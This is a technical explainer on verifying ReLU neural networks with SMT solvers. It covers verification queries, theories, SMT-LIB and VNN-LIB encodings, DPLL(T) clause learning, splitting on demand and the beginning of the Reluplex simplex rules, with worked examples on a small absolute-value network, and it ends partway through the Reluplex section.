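# Probabilistic satisfiability and SMT-based verification of neural networks

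## Verification queries, and theories given by signatures and interpretations

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some region, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. One family of methods states the requirement as a logical formula and passes it to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables make the formula true, given that symbols such as + and ≤ have their usual arithmetical meaning. Probabilistic satisfiability and related techniques add quantitative information, such as the probability of a statement or a distribution over the inputs, so that one can ask how often a network goes wrong as well as whether it can.

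A much-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot show that a network with continuous inputs has no fault between the tested points.

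### Networks, properties and queries

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Write V₁ for the vector of input values. Each later layer i has a matrix of weights Wᵢ and a vector of biases Bᵢ, and the values of a hidden layer are

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

and the function acts on each entry separately. ReLU is short for "rectified linear unit". The output layer often takes the weighted sum and leaves out the maximum. A ReLU neuron has two phases: it is active when its output equals its input, and inactive when its output is zero. If somebody told us the phase of every neuron, the whole network would collapse into a single linear function plus a constant, and checking it would be easy. The trouble is that the phases depend on the input.

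Katz and colleagues explain their solver on a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The weights into the hidden neurons are 1 and −1, the weights out of them are both 1, and all biases are zero, so the network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For positive x the first neuron passes x on and the second contributes nothing; for negative x the second neuron passes on −x. So f(x) = |x|. (The paper describes the output as always identical to the input. That is a slip, since f(−1) = 1, but the paper's own worked example keeps x between 0 and 1, where the two functions agree.)

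A property of a network is an implication of the form "if the input meets one condition, the output meets another". Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls these conditions the precondition and the postcondition, following the older vocabulary of program verification. In one ACAS Xu property, the precondition is that the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while one's own aircraft is fast. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500, where a low score marks a good action. Such properties are only partial specifications. Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly, but one can specify particular things the network should or should not do. Albarghouthi sides with those who think that finding the right properties is harder than verifying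 them.

To check a property with a solver, one looks for a way to break it. Let P(x) be the condition on the input, Q(y) the condition on the output, and N(x, y) a formula that is true exactly when y is the network's output on x. The property fails if and only if some x and y make P and N true and Q false. The verification query is therefore the formula

P(x) ∧ N(x, y) ∧ ¬Q(y)

with the output condition negated. If the solver answers sat, it has found a violating input, and anyone can confirm the find by running the network on it. If it answers unsat, no such input exists and the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs that satisfy P. Newcomers tend to stumble over the direction: "unsatisfiable" is the good news. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, state the same convention in the rules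 of the field's annual contest, where a specification file describes a counterexample and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description.

For the small network and the property "if −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 then f(x) < 1.5", the query consists of −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = f(x) and y ≥ 1.5. It is unsat because |x| never exceeds 1 on that interval. Widening the interval to −2 ≤ x ≤ 1 makes the query sat, with x = −2 as one witness.

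The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness, which makes sense for any classifier whatever its subject. A network is δ-locally-robust at a point a if it gives the same label to a and to every x whose coordinates each differ from those of a by at most δ. Suppose the network gives a the label k because output k has the highest score. The query then contains, for every coordinate i, the two inequalities aᵢ − δ ≤ xᵢ and xᵢ ≤ aᵢ + δ, and on the output side it requires that yⱼ ≥ yₖ for at least one other label j. The negated output condition is thus an "or" with one branch for each wrong label. (In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so the inequalities on the outputs turn round.)

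The small network becomes a classifier if we label an input "far" when f(x) ≥ 1 and "near" otherwise. At a = 2 the label is "far". With δ = 0.5, the query is 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 2.5 together with f(x) < 1. This is unsat, so the network is robust on that interval. With δ = 1.5, the interval extends down to 0.5, and the solver can return x = 0.75, which is labelled "near". Both results apply only to inputs near 2. Similarly, a proof of local robustness at one photograph does not imply robustness at another, which is the main reason to be careful with the word "verified" when the precondition is not given.

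### Boolean formulas

The simplest formulas a solver can receive are Boolean. An atom is a statement that is true or false, such as p or q. A literal is an atom or its negation. A clause is a disjunction of literals, for example ¬p ∨ q, and a formula in conjunctive normal form is a conjunction of clauses. Boolean satisfiability is the question whether some choice of true or false for every atom makes the whole formula true. For

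(p ∨ r) ∧ (¬p ∨ q) ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬r)

the choice of p and q true and r false works. For (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q nothing works, since the last two clauses make both atoms false and the first clause then fails. Conjunctive normal form is less of a restriction than it looks. A procedure known as Tseitin's transformation converts any Boolean formula into this form by adding a new atom for each compound part; the result is satisfiable exactly when the original is, and its size grows only in proportion. Solvers for such formulas search over the clauses by alternating guesses with forced consequences.

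In a formula about a network, the atoms are statements about numbers, and their truth values depend on one another. Albarghouthi gives the example x ≤ 0 ∧ x ≥ 10, which is unsatisfiable. Replacing the two inequalities with the letters p and q gives p ∧ q, which is satisfiable because the replacement discards the meanings of symbols such as ≤, 0 and 10. A theory specifies those meanings.

### Signatures, interpretations and theories

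*Formal Foundations*, part of the documentation of the SMT solver cvc5, sets out the full definitions, which come from first-order logic. A signature Σ is a vocabulary of sorts, such as Int and Real, which name domains; function symbols, such as +; and predicate symbols, such as <. Each function or predicate symbol takes a fixed number of arguments of fixed sorts, and a constant such as 0 counts as a function symbol with no arguments.

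A Σ-interpretation maps each sort to a non-empty set, each function symbol to a function on those sets, each predicate symbol to a relation, and each variable to an element. Under a given interpretation, every formula over Σ is either true or false. This definition does not require an interpretation to map + to addition, so it could map + to multiplication or to the function that always returns 7.

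A theory rules such readings out. Formally, it is a pair T = (Σ, **I**), where Σ is the vocabulary and **I** is the class of Σ-interpretations that the theory allows. Logic textbooks usually specify this class by a list of axioms, but SMT permits any specification, including "the real numbers with their usual operations". Katz and colleagues also require **I** to be closed under variable reassignment, meaning that if **I** contains an interpretation, it also contains every other one that differs from it only in the values of the variables. The theory thus fixes the meanings of the symbols and leaves the solver to find values for the variables.

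A formula φ is T-satisfiable if at least one interpretation in **I** makes it true, and T-unsatisfiable if none does. It is valid in T if every interpretation in **I** makes it true. As Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026) note in *The SMT-LIB Standard*, φ is valid in T exactly when ¬φ is T-unsatisfiable. This equivalence justifies negating the output condition. The property holds if P ∧ N ⇒ Q is valid, so a solver that handles only satisfiability can settle it by checking whether the negation, P ∧ N ∧ ¬Q, is T-unsatisfiable.

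Whether a formula is satisfiable depends on the theory as much as on the formula. Consider 0 < x ∧ x < 1:

- over the real numbers it is T-satisfiable, for example with x = 1/2;
- over the integers it is T-unsatisfiable.

The formula is the same string of symbols in both cases, and only the class **I** has changed. Even the meaning of the numerals depends on the interpretation. Barrett and colleagues note that a theory of sets could use 0 for the empty set and 1 for the universal set.

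For neural networks, the more important pair of theories is real arithmetic and floating-point arithmetic. The formula x + 1 = x is unsatisfiable over the reals but satisfiable in double-precision floating-point arithmetic, where x = 2⁵³ is a solution because x + 1 rounds to x. Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, while most solvers reason about them over the reals, so an unsat answer applies directly only to an idealised network that computes with real numbers.

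### From linear arithmetic to a theory with ReLUs

The theory of real arithmetic, T_ℝ, has as its signature all rational constants and the symbols +, −, ·, ≤ and ≥, and it allows only the standard reading of these over the real numbers. Linear real arithmetic is the fragment in which every multiplication has a constant on at least one side. Its atoms all reduce to the form

c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ ⋈ d

where the cᵢ and d are rational constants and ⋈ is =, ≤ or ≥. The absolute values in a robustness query fit too, since |x − a| ≤ δ is just x − a ≤ δ together with a − x ≤ δ. If such a formula has a solution at all, it has one in rational numbers, and a computer can write that solution down exactly.

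Replacing a strict inequality with a non-strict one can produce a false counterexample. The small network satisfies the property "f(x) ≤ 1 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1", whose negated output condition is y > 1. If a user enters y ≥ 1 because their tool accepts only non-strict inequalities, the query becomes sat with x = 1, but f(1) = 1 and the property still holds. Extensions of the simplex method, the standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, handle strict inequalities directly. Katz and colleagues omit strict inequalities only to keep their presentation simple.

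The weighted sums in a network are linear equations already, but a ReLU is not linear. One can still express it in linear real arithmetic by means of an "or":

(x ≥ 0 ∧ y = x) ∨ (x ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0).

This is correct, and it is practical for a handful of neurons. But each neuron adds one such disjunction, so a network with n neurons can force the Boolean part of the solver to go through 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Katz and colleagues report that this worst case occurs in practice.

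Their alternative is to enlarge the theory. The theory of reals and ReLUs, T_ℝR, adds a two-argument predicate ReLU to the signature of T_ℝ and requires of every interpretation that ReLU(x, y) hold exactly when y = max(0, x). The predicate does not make the theory more expressive, because the disjunction above already defines it. But it makes each ReLU a single atom, so the part of the solver that handles arithmetic can deal with it whole and may never need to split it into two cases. Because ReLU is a predicate relating two variables, the variables may hold values that do not yet match during the search, and the solver can repair the mismatch later.

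The encoding of a network follows from this. Each hidden neuron v becomes two variables. The backward variable vᵇ is the weighted sum that arrives from the preceding layer, and the forward variable vᶠ is the value that goes on to the next. A linear equation defines vᵇ in terms of the forward variables one layer down, and the atom ReLU(vᵇ, vᶠ) ties the two together. For the network that computes |x|, with input x and output y, the result is five atoms:

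```
v₁ᵇ = x
v₂ᵇ = −x
ReLU(v₁ᵇ, v₁ᶠ)
ReLU(v₂ᵇ, v₂ᶠ)
y = v₁ᶠ + v₂ᶠ
```

The query from earlier joins these five atoms and −1 ≤ x, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5 with "and", so it has eight atoms and no "or". The assignment x = −1, v₁ᵇ = −1, v₁ᶠ = 0, v₂ᵇ = 1, v₂ᶠ = 1, y = 1 satisfies the first five. The value of x determines all the other variables, as it should, since a network has only one output for each input.

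The encoding grows linearly with the size of the network. Each ReLU neuron adds two variables, one equation and one ReLU atom, and each output adds a variable and an equation. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, 300 ReLU neurons and 5 outputs, so its encoding has 610 variables, 305 equations and 300 ReLU atoms. The query is therefore quick to construct, and when verification takes a long time, that time is spent solving it.

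For networks built from piecewise linear functions, the translation is exact, meaning that every run of the network satisfies the formula and every satisfying assignment is a run of the network. With other activation functions, only one of these holds. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has no exact description in linear arithmetic, so Albarghouthi encloses its curve in a chain of boxes. For example, the formula permits any output between 0.5 and about 0.73 for an input between 0 and 1. This relaxation still contains every true behaviour of the network, so an unsat answer is still a proof, but a sat answer may correspond to an output that the network never produces.

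### How people write queries down

SMT solvers share an input language, SMT-LIB. The initiative behind it dates from 2003, its library holds more than 400,000 benchmark problems, and the current version of the standard is 2.7. The language puts operators in front of their arguments, as Lisp does. SMT-LIB's standard theories have no ReLU predicate, so a query about the small network has to spell the function out as an if-then-else (`ite`):

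```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (>= z 0.0) z 0.0))
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (= y (+ (relu x) (relu (- x)))))
(assert (and (<= (- 1.0) x) (<= x 1.0)))
(assert (>= y 1.5))
(check-sat)
```

The first line selects a theory, linear real arithmetic, and restricts it to formulas without quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"). When the solver runs the last line, it returns the verdict unsat.

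An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, including the network's weights. This is awkward when there are millions of them, and it means the formula describes a transcription of the network rather than the file somebody will deploy. Verification tools for networks therefore mostly use a second language, VNN-LIB, for the conditions on inputs and outputs. The network stays in a separate file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models.

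Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list the faults of version 1.0 of VNN-LIB. It had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible dialects. It also had no types for numbers and no definition of what a query means, and it allowed only one network with one input and one output. This last restriction ruled out some ordinary questions. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying machine-learning programs, gives the example of a specification that feeds one network's output into another. CAISAR works around the restriction by building a new network that contains both originals and part of the specification. Roy and colleagues object to merging networks this way because the merged file is no longer the one that will run and because a solver cannot share what it learns between two copies of the same network.

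Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and the paper on its foundations followed in May 2026. After a line with the version number, the query about the small network reads:

```
(declare-network absnet
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.5))
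```

A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values in hidden layers. It can also declare that two networks are equal. Global robustness requires this because it compares a network's outputs on any two nearby inputs, which takes two copies of the network. A query can also declare that two networks have the same structure with different weights, which is useful for comparing a network with a retrained or compressed version.

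The meaning of a query is now defined mathematically as well. Given the network files, a query is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the declared inputs makes every assertion true, with the outputs computed by the networks. ONNX has no formal semantics of its own and keeps changing, so Roy and colleagues introduced what they call a network theory. This lists everything VNN-LIB requires from a model format, such as which number types exist, which values each type contains and which function a model file denotes. It has the same role as the class **I** in T = (Σ, **I**). A new release of ONNX requires a new network theory but no change to VNN-LIB. They also wrote the definitions in Agda, a proof assistant, to check mechanically that they fit together.

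Input types make the choice between real and floating-point arithmetic explicit. Declaring an input as `float32` makes the query about the network as it runs. Declaring it as `real`, as in the query above, explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on the real numbers, so the answer may be wrong for the deployed network because of rounding. Roy and colleagues would have preferred not to need the second option, but without it the standard would have excluded the many existing solvers that reason over the reals. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided that people who report the results also report the type.

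Uptake of version 2.0 has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that in the July 2026 competition every benchmark in the main track had a 2.0 specification, and some in the extended track had only that. The tools could read most of these specifications and used the 1.0 files when they encountered unsupported constructs. The organisers aim to move fully to 2.0 in 2027.

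## How an SMT solver combines Boolean search with a theory solver

Most SMT solvers divide a query between two programs. A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) engine handles "and", "or" and "not", and treats each inequality as a Boolean variable. A theory solver handles the inequalities themselves, but it accepts only a list of literals joined by "and". The DPLL(T) architecture connects the two. T stands for the theory, and DPLL for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, whose Boolean search procedure dates from 1960 and 1962. The architecture's weak point on neural networks is how many times the SAT engine has to call the theory solver.

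### Clause learning

The original DPLL procedure is a depth-first search. It guesses a truth value for one atom, works out what follows, and reverses the latest guess when it reaches a contradiction. Modern engines use conflict-driven clause learning, which also turns each contradiction into a new clause. Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006), in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, describe such engines by a handful of rules. The rules act on a formula F and a list M of the literals that the engine currently takes to be true, with a mark on those it has guessed. One of their examples, with letters for their numbered atoms, is

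(¬p ∨ q) ∧ (¬r ∨ s) ∧ (¬t ∨ ¬u) ∧ (u ∨ ¬t ∨ ¬q).

The search can run as follows.

1. The engine guesses p. The first clause now has only one literal left that could make it true, so q must be true. This step is called unit propagation.
2. It guesses r, and the second clause gives s.
3. It guesses t, and the third clause gives ¬u. Every literal of the fourth clause is now false, which is a conflict.

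Plain backtracking would reverse t and keep r and s, although r and s have nothing to do with the conflict. Clause learning traces the cause, starting from the false clause, u ∨ ¬t ∨ ¬q, and finding the clause that forced u to be false, ¬t ∨ ¬u. Whatever the value of u, one of these two clauses has to be true because of its other literals, so together they imply ¬t ∨ ¬q. The engine repeats this inference, called resolution, until the resulting clause contains only one literal that has become false since the latest guess. Here a single step is enough.

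The new clause rules out having both q and t true. If it had been in the formula from the start, the engine would have derived ¬t right after q, before it guessed r. So the engine jumps back to that point, deletes r, s, t and ¬u from M, and adds ¬t, which leaves M as p, q, ¬t. It can then guess r again and propagate s to complete a satisfying assignment, with either value for u.

The engine usually keeps the learned clause, which prevents the same clash between q and t anywhere else in the search. A learned clause need not mention any guess. In a larger example from the same paper, one guess leads to six propagated literals and then a conflict, and five resolution steps produce a three-literal clause that does not include the guess. Engines later delete clauses that have stopped being useful, and they occasionally empty M and restart with the learned clauses in place. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues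 point out that, for some families of formulas, the shortest proof that basic DPLL can find is exponentially longer than the shortest resolution proof, and that adding both learning and restarts closes this gap.

The solver's answers are correct. Every learned clause follows from F, and every literal in M that is not a guess follows from F together with the guesses before it. So if a clause becomes false while M contains no guesses, F is contradictory and the answer is unsat. If every atom has a value and no clause is false, M is a satisfying assignment.

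We can show that the search ends by counting the literals in M before the first guess, then those from the first guess up to the second, and so on. In the example, the jump changes this sequence of counts from 0, 2, 2, 2 to 0, 3, which comes later in dictionary order. Guessing, propagating and jumping back all move the sequence later in this order, and a finite number of atoms allows only a finite number of sequences. Learning and forgetting leave M unchanged, so an implementation must not alternate between them forever. It must also let the intervals between restarts grow.

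### Adding the theory

To use such an engine on arithmetic, an SMT solver replaces each atom with a Boolean variable. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example

x ≥ y ∧ (y > 0 ∨ x > 0) ∧ y ≤ 0,

which becomes A ∧ (B ∨ C) ∧ ¬B, since y ≤ 0 is the negation of y > 0. The result is the Boolean abstraction of the formula. If it is unsatisfiable, so is the original, because the theory can only remove possibilities. Here the SAT engine finds A true, B false and C true. Translated back, this is the list x ≥ y, y ≤ 0, x > 0, and the theory solver finds values that fit, such as x = 1 and y = 0. The answer is sat, with these values as the model.

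If the first atom is instead x ≤ y, the abstraction and the engine's proposal stay the same, but x ≤ y, y ≤ 0 and x > 0 cannot all hold. The theory solver returns these three literals as an explanation, and the SMT solver adds the clause ¬A ∨ B ∨ ¬C. This clause is a theory lemma, which means it is true in every interpretation the theory allows. Adding it makes the abstraction unsatisfiable too.

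A good explanation is short. The theory solver could return all of M, but the resulting clause would exclude little more than that one assignment. In an example from Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, M may contain thousands of literals from a large formula, but the contradiction involves only four.

The simplest version of this scheme has the theory solver check only complete assignments and restarts the search after each lemma. Practical solvers check M as it grows and treat the lemma as an ordinary conflict, so the engine analyses it and jumps back as described above. They may also use theory propagation, in which the theory solver looks for atoms of the formula whose truth values already follow from M, and the engine adds these to M instead of guessing them.

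Difference logic provides a simple example of how a theory solver works. It is a small fragment of arithmetic in which every atom has the form a ≤ b + k for a constant k. The solver keeps a graph with an arrow of length k from a to b for each such literal. The literals contradict one another exactly when the graph has a cycle of negative total length. For example, a ≤ b − 2, b ≤ c + 1 and c ≤ a form a cycle of length −1, which means a ≤ a − 1, and the literals on the cycle are the explanation for the conflict. Theory propagation uses the same graph. The first two literals imply a ≤ c − 1, so if the atom a ≤ c + 3 occurs in the formula, it must be true.

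How much a solver should propagate depends on the theory. For difference logic, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that propagating every consequence before each guess usually made their solver faster by several orders of magnitude. For equations between terms with unspecified functions, finding every consequence was too slow, and a partial search worked better. Their solver, Barcelogic, won four divisions of the 2005 SMT competition.

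The two programs need to exchange very little information. The engine sends the theory solver the literals it has added to M and the number to remove after a jump. It can also query the theory solver for whether M is consistent, which atoms follow from M, and why a propagated literal followed. Because the theory solver never uses the clauses and the engine never uses the meaning of a literal, one can switch to a different theory by replacing only the theory solver.

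The correctness argument for the SAT engine still holds when "follows from F" is replaced by "follows from F in the theory T". In addition to the conditions on forgetting and restarts, it requires that the theory solver can decide every conjunction of literals, and that the engine returns sat only after the theory solver has confirmed that M is consistent. Earlier checks can be faster and incomplete. Linear real arithmetic meets the first requirement because the simplex method decides conjunctions of linear constraints. A DPLL(T) solver with exact arithmetic will therefore eventually return the correct result for any query about a ReLU network, but how long this takes is an open question.

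### The small network, worked in full

Take the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and ask for an input in [−1, 1] with output at least 1.5. Write v₁ᶠ and v₂ᶠ for the outputs of the two neurons. Four atoms must hold in any case:

−1 ≤ x, x ≤ 1, y = v₁ᶠ + v₂ᶠ, y ≥ 1.5.

Each neuron contributes an "or" between its two phases:

(x ≥ 0 ∧ v₁ᶠ = x) ∨ (x ≤ 0 ∧ v₁ᶠ = 0)

(−x ≥ 0 ∧ v₂ᶠ = −x) ∨ (−x ≤ 0 ∧ v₂ᶠ = 0)

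With a Boolean atom a₁ for "neuron 1 is active", the first disjunction becomes four clauses: ¬a₁ ∨ x ≥ 0, ¬a₁ ∨ v₁ᶠ = x, a₁ ∨ x ≤ 0, and a₁ ∨ v₁ᶠ = 0. The second becomes four more in the same way, with an atom a₂.

The engine puts the four unconditional atoms into M and guesses a₁. Propagation adds x ≥ 0 and v₁ᶠ = x. The theory solver finds no contradiction because nothing restricts v₂ᶠ yet. For example, x = 0, v₁ᶠ = 0 and v₂ᶠ = y = 1.5 satisfy everything in M.

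The engine then guesses a₂, which adds −x ≥ 0 and v₂ᶠ = −x. Now y = x − x = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. The explanation consists of v₁ᶠ = x, v₂ᶠ = −x, y = v₁ᶠ + v₂ᶠ and y ≥ 1.5. The last two hold unconditionally, and the first two come from a₁ and a₂, so the engine can learn ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂. It jumps back to just after a₁ and adds ¬a₂, which gives v₂ᶠ = 0. Then y = x ≤ 1, which again contradicts y ≥ 1.5, so the engine learns ¬a₁ ∨ a₂. Resolving the two learned clauses gives ¬a₁.

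The engine jumps back to the beginning, where M contains no guesses, and adds ¬a₁. Neuron 1 is now inactive for good and v₁ᶠ = 0. A guess of a₂ gives y = −x ≤ 1 and fails. The engine learns ¬a₂, which makes y = 0 and fails as well. M contains no guesses at this point, so the answer is unsat. The whole run took three guesses and four theory conflicts:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Consequence for the output | Clause |
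|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | y = x − x = 0 | ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂ |
| active | inactive | y = x ≤ 1 | ¬a₁ ∨ a₂ |
| inactive | active | y = −x ≤ 1 | a₁ ∨ ¬a₂ |
| inactive | inactive | y = 0 | a₁ ∨ a₂ |

Theory propagation would shorten the run. Once v₁ᶠ = x is in M, the bounds x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5 force v₂ᶠ to be at least 0.5, so the atom v₂ᶠ = 0 is false. The atom v₂ᶠ = −x is also false, since it would make the output zero. This rules out both phases of neuron 2, so the engine reaches a conflict without guessing a₂. But each deduction requires solving a linear arithmetic problem, so part of the work only moves from the engine to the theory solver.

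Every clause in the table involves both neurons, which is why the method takes so much computation. Until a neuron's phase is fixed, the encoding doesn't limit its output, so that output can make up any shortfall from the 1.5. If x > 0, neuron 2 must be inactive. But the solver has only the constraint x ≥ 0, and x = 0 allows either phase, so it still has to rule out a₂.

The same thing happens in a larger network that takes m inputs, each between −1 and 1, and computes |x₁| + … + |xₘ| with two ReLUs per input. Suppose the solver has to find an input that gives an output of at least m + 0.5. No such input exists, but setting all inputs to zero is compatible with every combination of phases, so a combination fails only because the output is too small. An explanation of that failure has to name a phase for each of the n = 2m neurons, so the resulting clause excludes only one of the 2ⁿ combinations.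 There are 1,048,576 combinations for ten inputs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Real networks often allow shorter explanations, but the growth that Katz and colleagues saw in practice with this encoding also appeared when they encoded networks as mixed integer problems (linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers).

Newer methods exclude far more cases at a time, but the number of cases left still grows exponentially. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) write that this is true even of branch and bound, which discards cases by computing bounds on neuron values: the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of important variables. More time helps little when there are many such variables, because the number of branches a tool can process grows only linearly with the time limit.

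### The first attempts on neural networks

Researchers began trying to verify neural networks in the early 2000s, mainly for avionics. In their survey, Leofante and colleagues date the approach based on automated reasoning from a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, two of the survey's four authors. Pulina and Tacchella's networks used sigmoids, so they replaced each one with a piecewise-linear relaxation and passed the resulting Boolean combination of linear constraints to an existing solver, HySAT.

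Because a sat answer about a relaxation may not hold for the real network, the method runs the real network on each counterexample. If the real output is safe, the counterexample is spurious, and the method makes the approximation finer and tries again. A parameter sets how fine the next approximation is, regardless of the counterexample, so the method is called "counterexample-triggered" refinement, in contrast to the better-known "counterexample-guided" refinement. Networks retrained with spurious counterexamples added to the training data kept their outputs closer to the safe range.

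*Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a blog post about the paper, describes its case study. A network with three hidden units and 141 training examples predicted the position of the end of a robot arm from six joint angles, and the method proved that its predictions stayed within a safe region. The post reasonably questions the choice of property, since an output that must stay within a range can simply be clamped to it. A follow-up by Pulina and Tacchella examined a condition they called local safety. On the post's tentative reading, this condition requires inputs close to a training example to produce outputs close to that example's output, which resembles what people now call local robustness.

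These encodings were still practical only for small networks. Tacchella (2011) reported in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* that they were hard for the best SMT solvers of the time. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) gives the size of the networks in the 2010 work as 6 nodes, presumably counting outputs as well as hidden units. According to Katz and colleagues, the largest networks Pulina and Tacchella had verified by 2012 had 20 hidden nodes.

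### Splitting on demand

In the disjunctive encoding, the SAT engine receives both phases of every neuron at the start, including neurons whose phase does not affect the answer. The ReLU(x, y) atoms of the theory T_ℝR avoid this, but a conjunction of them still leaves the choice of phases open, so the theory solver sometimes has to split cases. It would then need its own machinery for guessing and backtracking, duplicating that of the SAT engine.

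In *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories*, Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2006) proposed that the theory solver pass the split to the engine as a clause. Their first example comes from the theory of arrays. Suppose a program writes the value v at position i of an array, and position j holds the same value before and after. Then either i and j differ, or position i already contained v. When the theory solver needs to split on these cases, it sends the engine a theory lemma containing both alternatives and pauses. The engine picks one, propagates, and calls the theory solver again with a longer M. If the choice leads to a contradiction, the engine learns from it as from any other conflict.

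The lemma may contain atoms that do not occur in the query. The original DPLL(T) fixes the set of atoms, and its termination proof depends on this. If a theory solver could keep adding atoms, the search might never finish. Barrett and colleagues restore termination by requiring that, for each query, some finite set contains every literal the theory solver could have the engine split on. The set does not have to be computed, because the proof only requires that it exists. When the engine has no steps left, the theory solver must either decide whether M is consistent or supply a clause that lets the search continue. Lemmas may also introduce new constants, in which case the enlarged formula is no longer equivalent to the original but is satisfiable in exactly the same cases.

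The same mechanism lets solvers for different theories work together. For example, the formula a = b ∧ f(a) − c ≤ 3 ∧ f(b) − c ≥ 4, where f is an unspecified function, is unsatisfiable. A solver for equations can derive f(a) = f(b) but cannot do arithmetic. An arithmetic solver treats f(a) and f(b) as unrelated quantities and finds no contradiction. Once the engine splits on whether the two are equal, the equation solver rejects the case where they differ, and the arithmetic solver rejects the case where they are equal.

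For a ReLU with input vᵇ, the clause is simply

vᵇ ≥ 0 ∨ vᵇ ≤ 0.

This clause is true of every real number, so adding it cannot change whether the formula is satisfiable, but it makes the engine choose a phase. The two inequalities for each neuron are the only new atoms, so n neurons add at most 2n of them and the finiteness condition holds. In the worst case the engine still goes through 2ⁿ combinations of phases. It goes through fewer when the theory solver never requests a split for some neurons. How many fewer depends on how much progress the theory solver can make on a ReLU whose phase is still open.

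## Reluplex: the simplex method extended to ReLU constraints

Reluplex is a theory solver that can work on a ReLU while its phase is undecided. Katz and colleagues based it on the simplex method, which starts from an assignment that violates some of the given inequalities and corrects one variable at a time. Reluplex also allows the assignment to violate ReLU constraints temporarily, and it corrects a mismatch between a neuron's two variables much as simplex corrects a violated inequality. It splits on a neuron only when these corrections keep failing.

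### Simplex as a set of rules

Textbooks usually present simplex as a way to maximise a linear function. A theory solver needs only the first phase of the method, which looks for any solution at all. Katz and colleagues write this phase as a calculus, meaning a few rules that each have a condition and an effect on the current configuration. A configuration consists of

- a set of basic variables;
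- a tableau, which has one equation for each basic variable and expresses it in terms of the non-basic ones;
- a lower and an upper bound for every variable, either of which may be infinite;
- an assignment, which gives every variable a value.

To enter an atom such as p + 2q ≤ 4, the solver creates a basic variable s, adds s = p + 2q to the tableau and records 4 as the upper bound of s. If the atom is an equation, the lower and upper bounds of s are equal. All variables start at 0. This satisfies every equation in the tableau, since none has a constant term, but it may violate some bounds.

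Two operations change the configuration. An update gives a non-basic variable a new value and recalculates the basic variables from their equations. A pivot exchanges a basic variable for a non-basic one by solving the basic variable's equation for the non-basic variable and substituting the result into the remaining equations. Pivoting changes which variables the solver can set directly, but doesn't change any variable's value. Both operations keep every equation true, so the solver only has to bring the variables within their bounds.

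| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Update | A non-basic variable is outside its bounds | Move it to a value within them |
| Pivot | A basic variable is outside its bounds, and some variable in its equation has slack | Exchange the two |
| Failure | A basic variable is outside its bounds, and no variable in its equation has slack | Answer unsat |
| Success | Every variable is within its bounds | Answer sat |

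A non-basic variable has slack if it has room within its own bounds to move in the direction that brings the basic variable closer to the bound it violates. If the basic variable is too low, for example, a non-basic variable with a positive coefficient has slack when it is below its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient has slack when it is above its lower bound.

Suppose p and q both lie between 0 and 1, and p + q must be at least 3. The tableau is s = p + q, and s starts at 0, which is too low. The solver pivots s with p, giving p = s − q, and updates s to 3. This makes p = 3, which is too high. Raising q would lower p, so the solver pivots again, giving q = s − p, and updates p to 1. Now q = 2, which is also too high. To lower q, either s would have to fall or p would have to rise, but s is at its lower bound and p is at its upper bound. The Failure rule therefore applies, and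 the solver returns unsat.

No solution exists because the last equation, q = s − p, makes q at least 3 − 1 = 2, which exceeds its upper bound of 1. The contradictory bounds s ≥ 3, p ≤ 1 and q ≤ 1 form the short explanation that a SAT engine needs for a conflict clause.

When several pivots are possible, some sequences of choices can return to an earlier configuration and repeat forever. Bland's rule prevents this by always choosing the eligible variable that comes first in a fixed order.

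### The rules for ReLUs

A Reluplex configuration adds one part to a simplex configuration, the set R of ReLU pairs. For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), R contains ⟨v₁ᵇ, v₁ᶠ⟩ and ⟨v₂ᵇ, v₂ᶠ⟩. A pair is broken when the value of vᶠ differs from max(0, vᵇ). Reluplex keeps the simplex rules Update, Pivot and Failure, adds four rules, and replaces Success with a stricter version.

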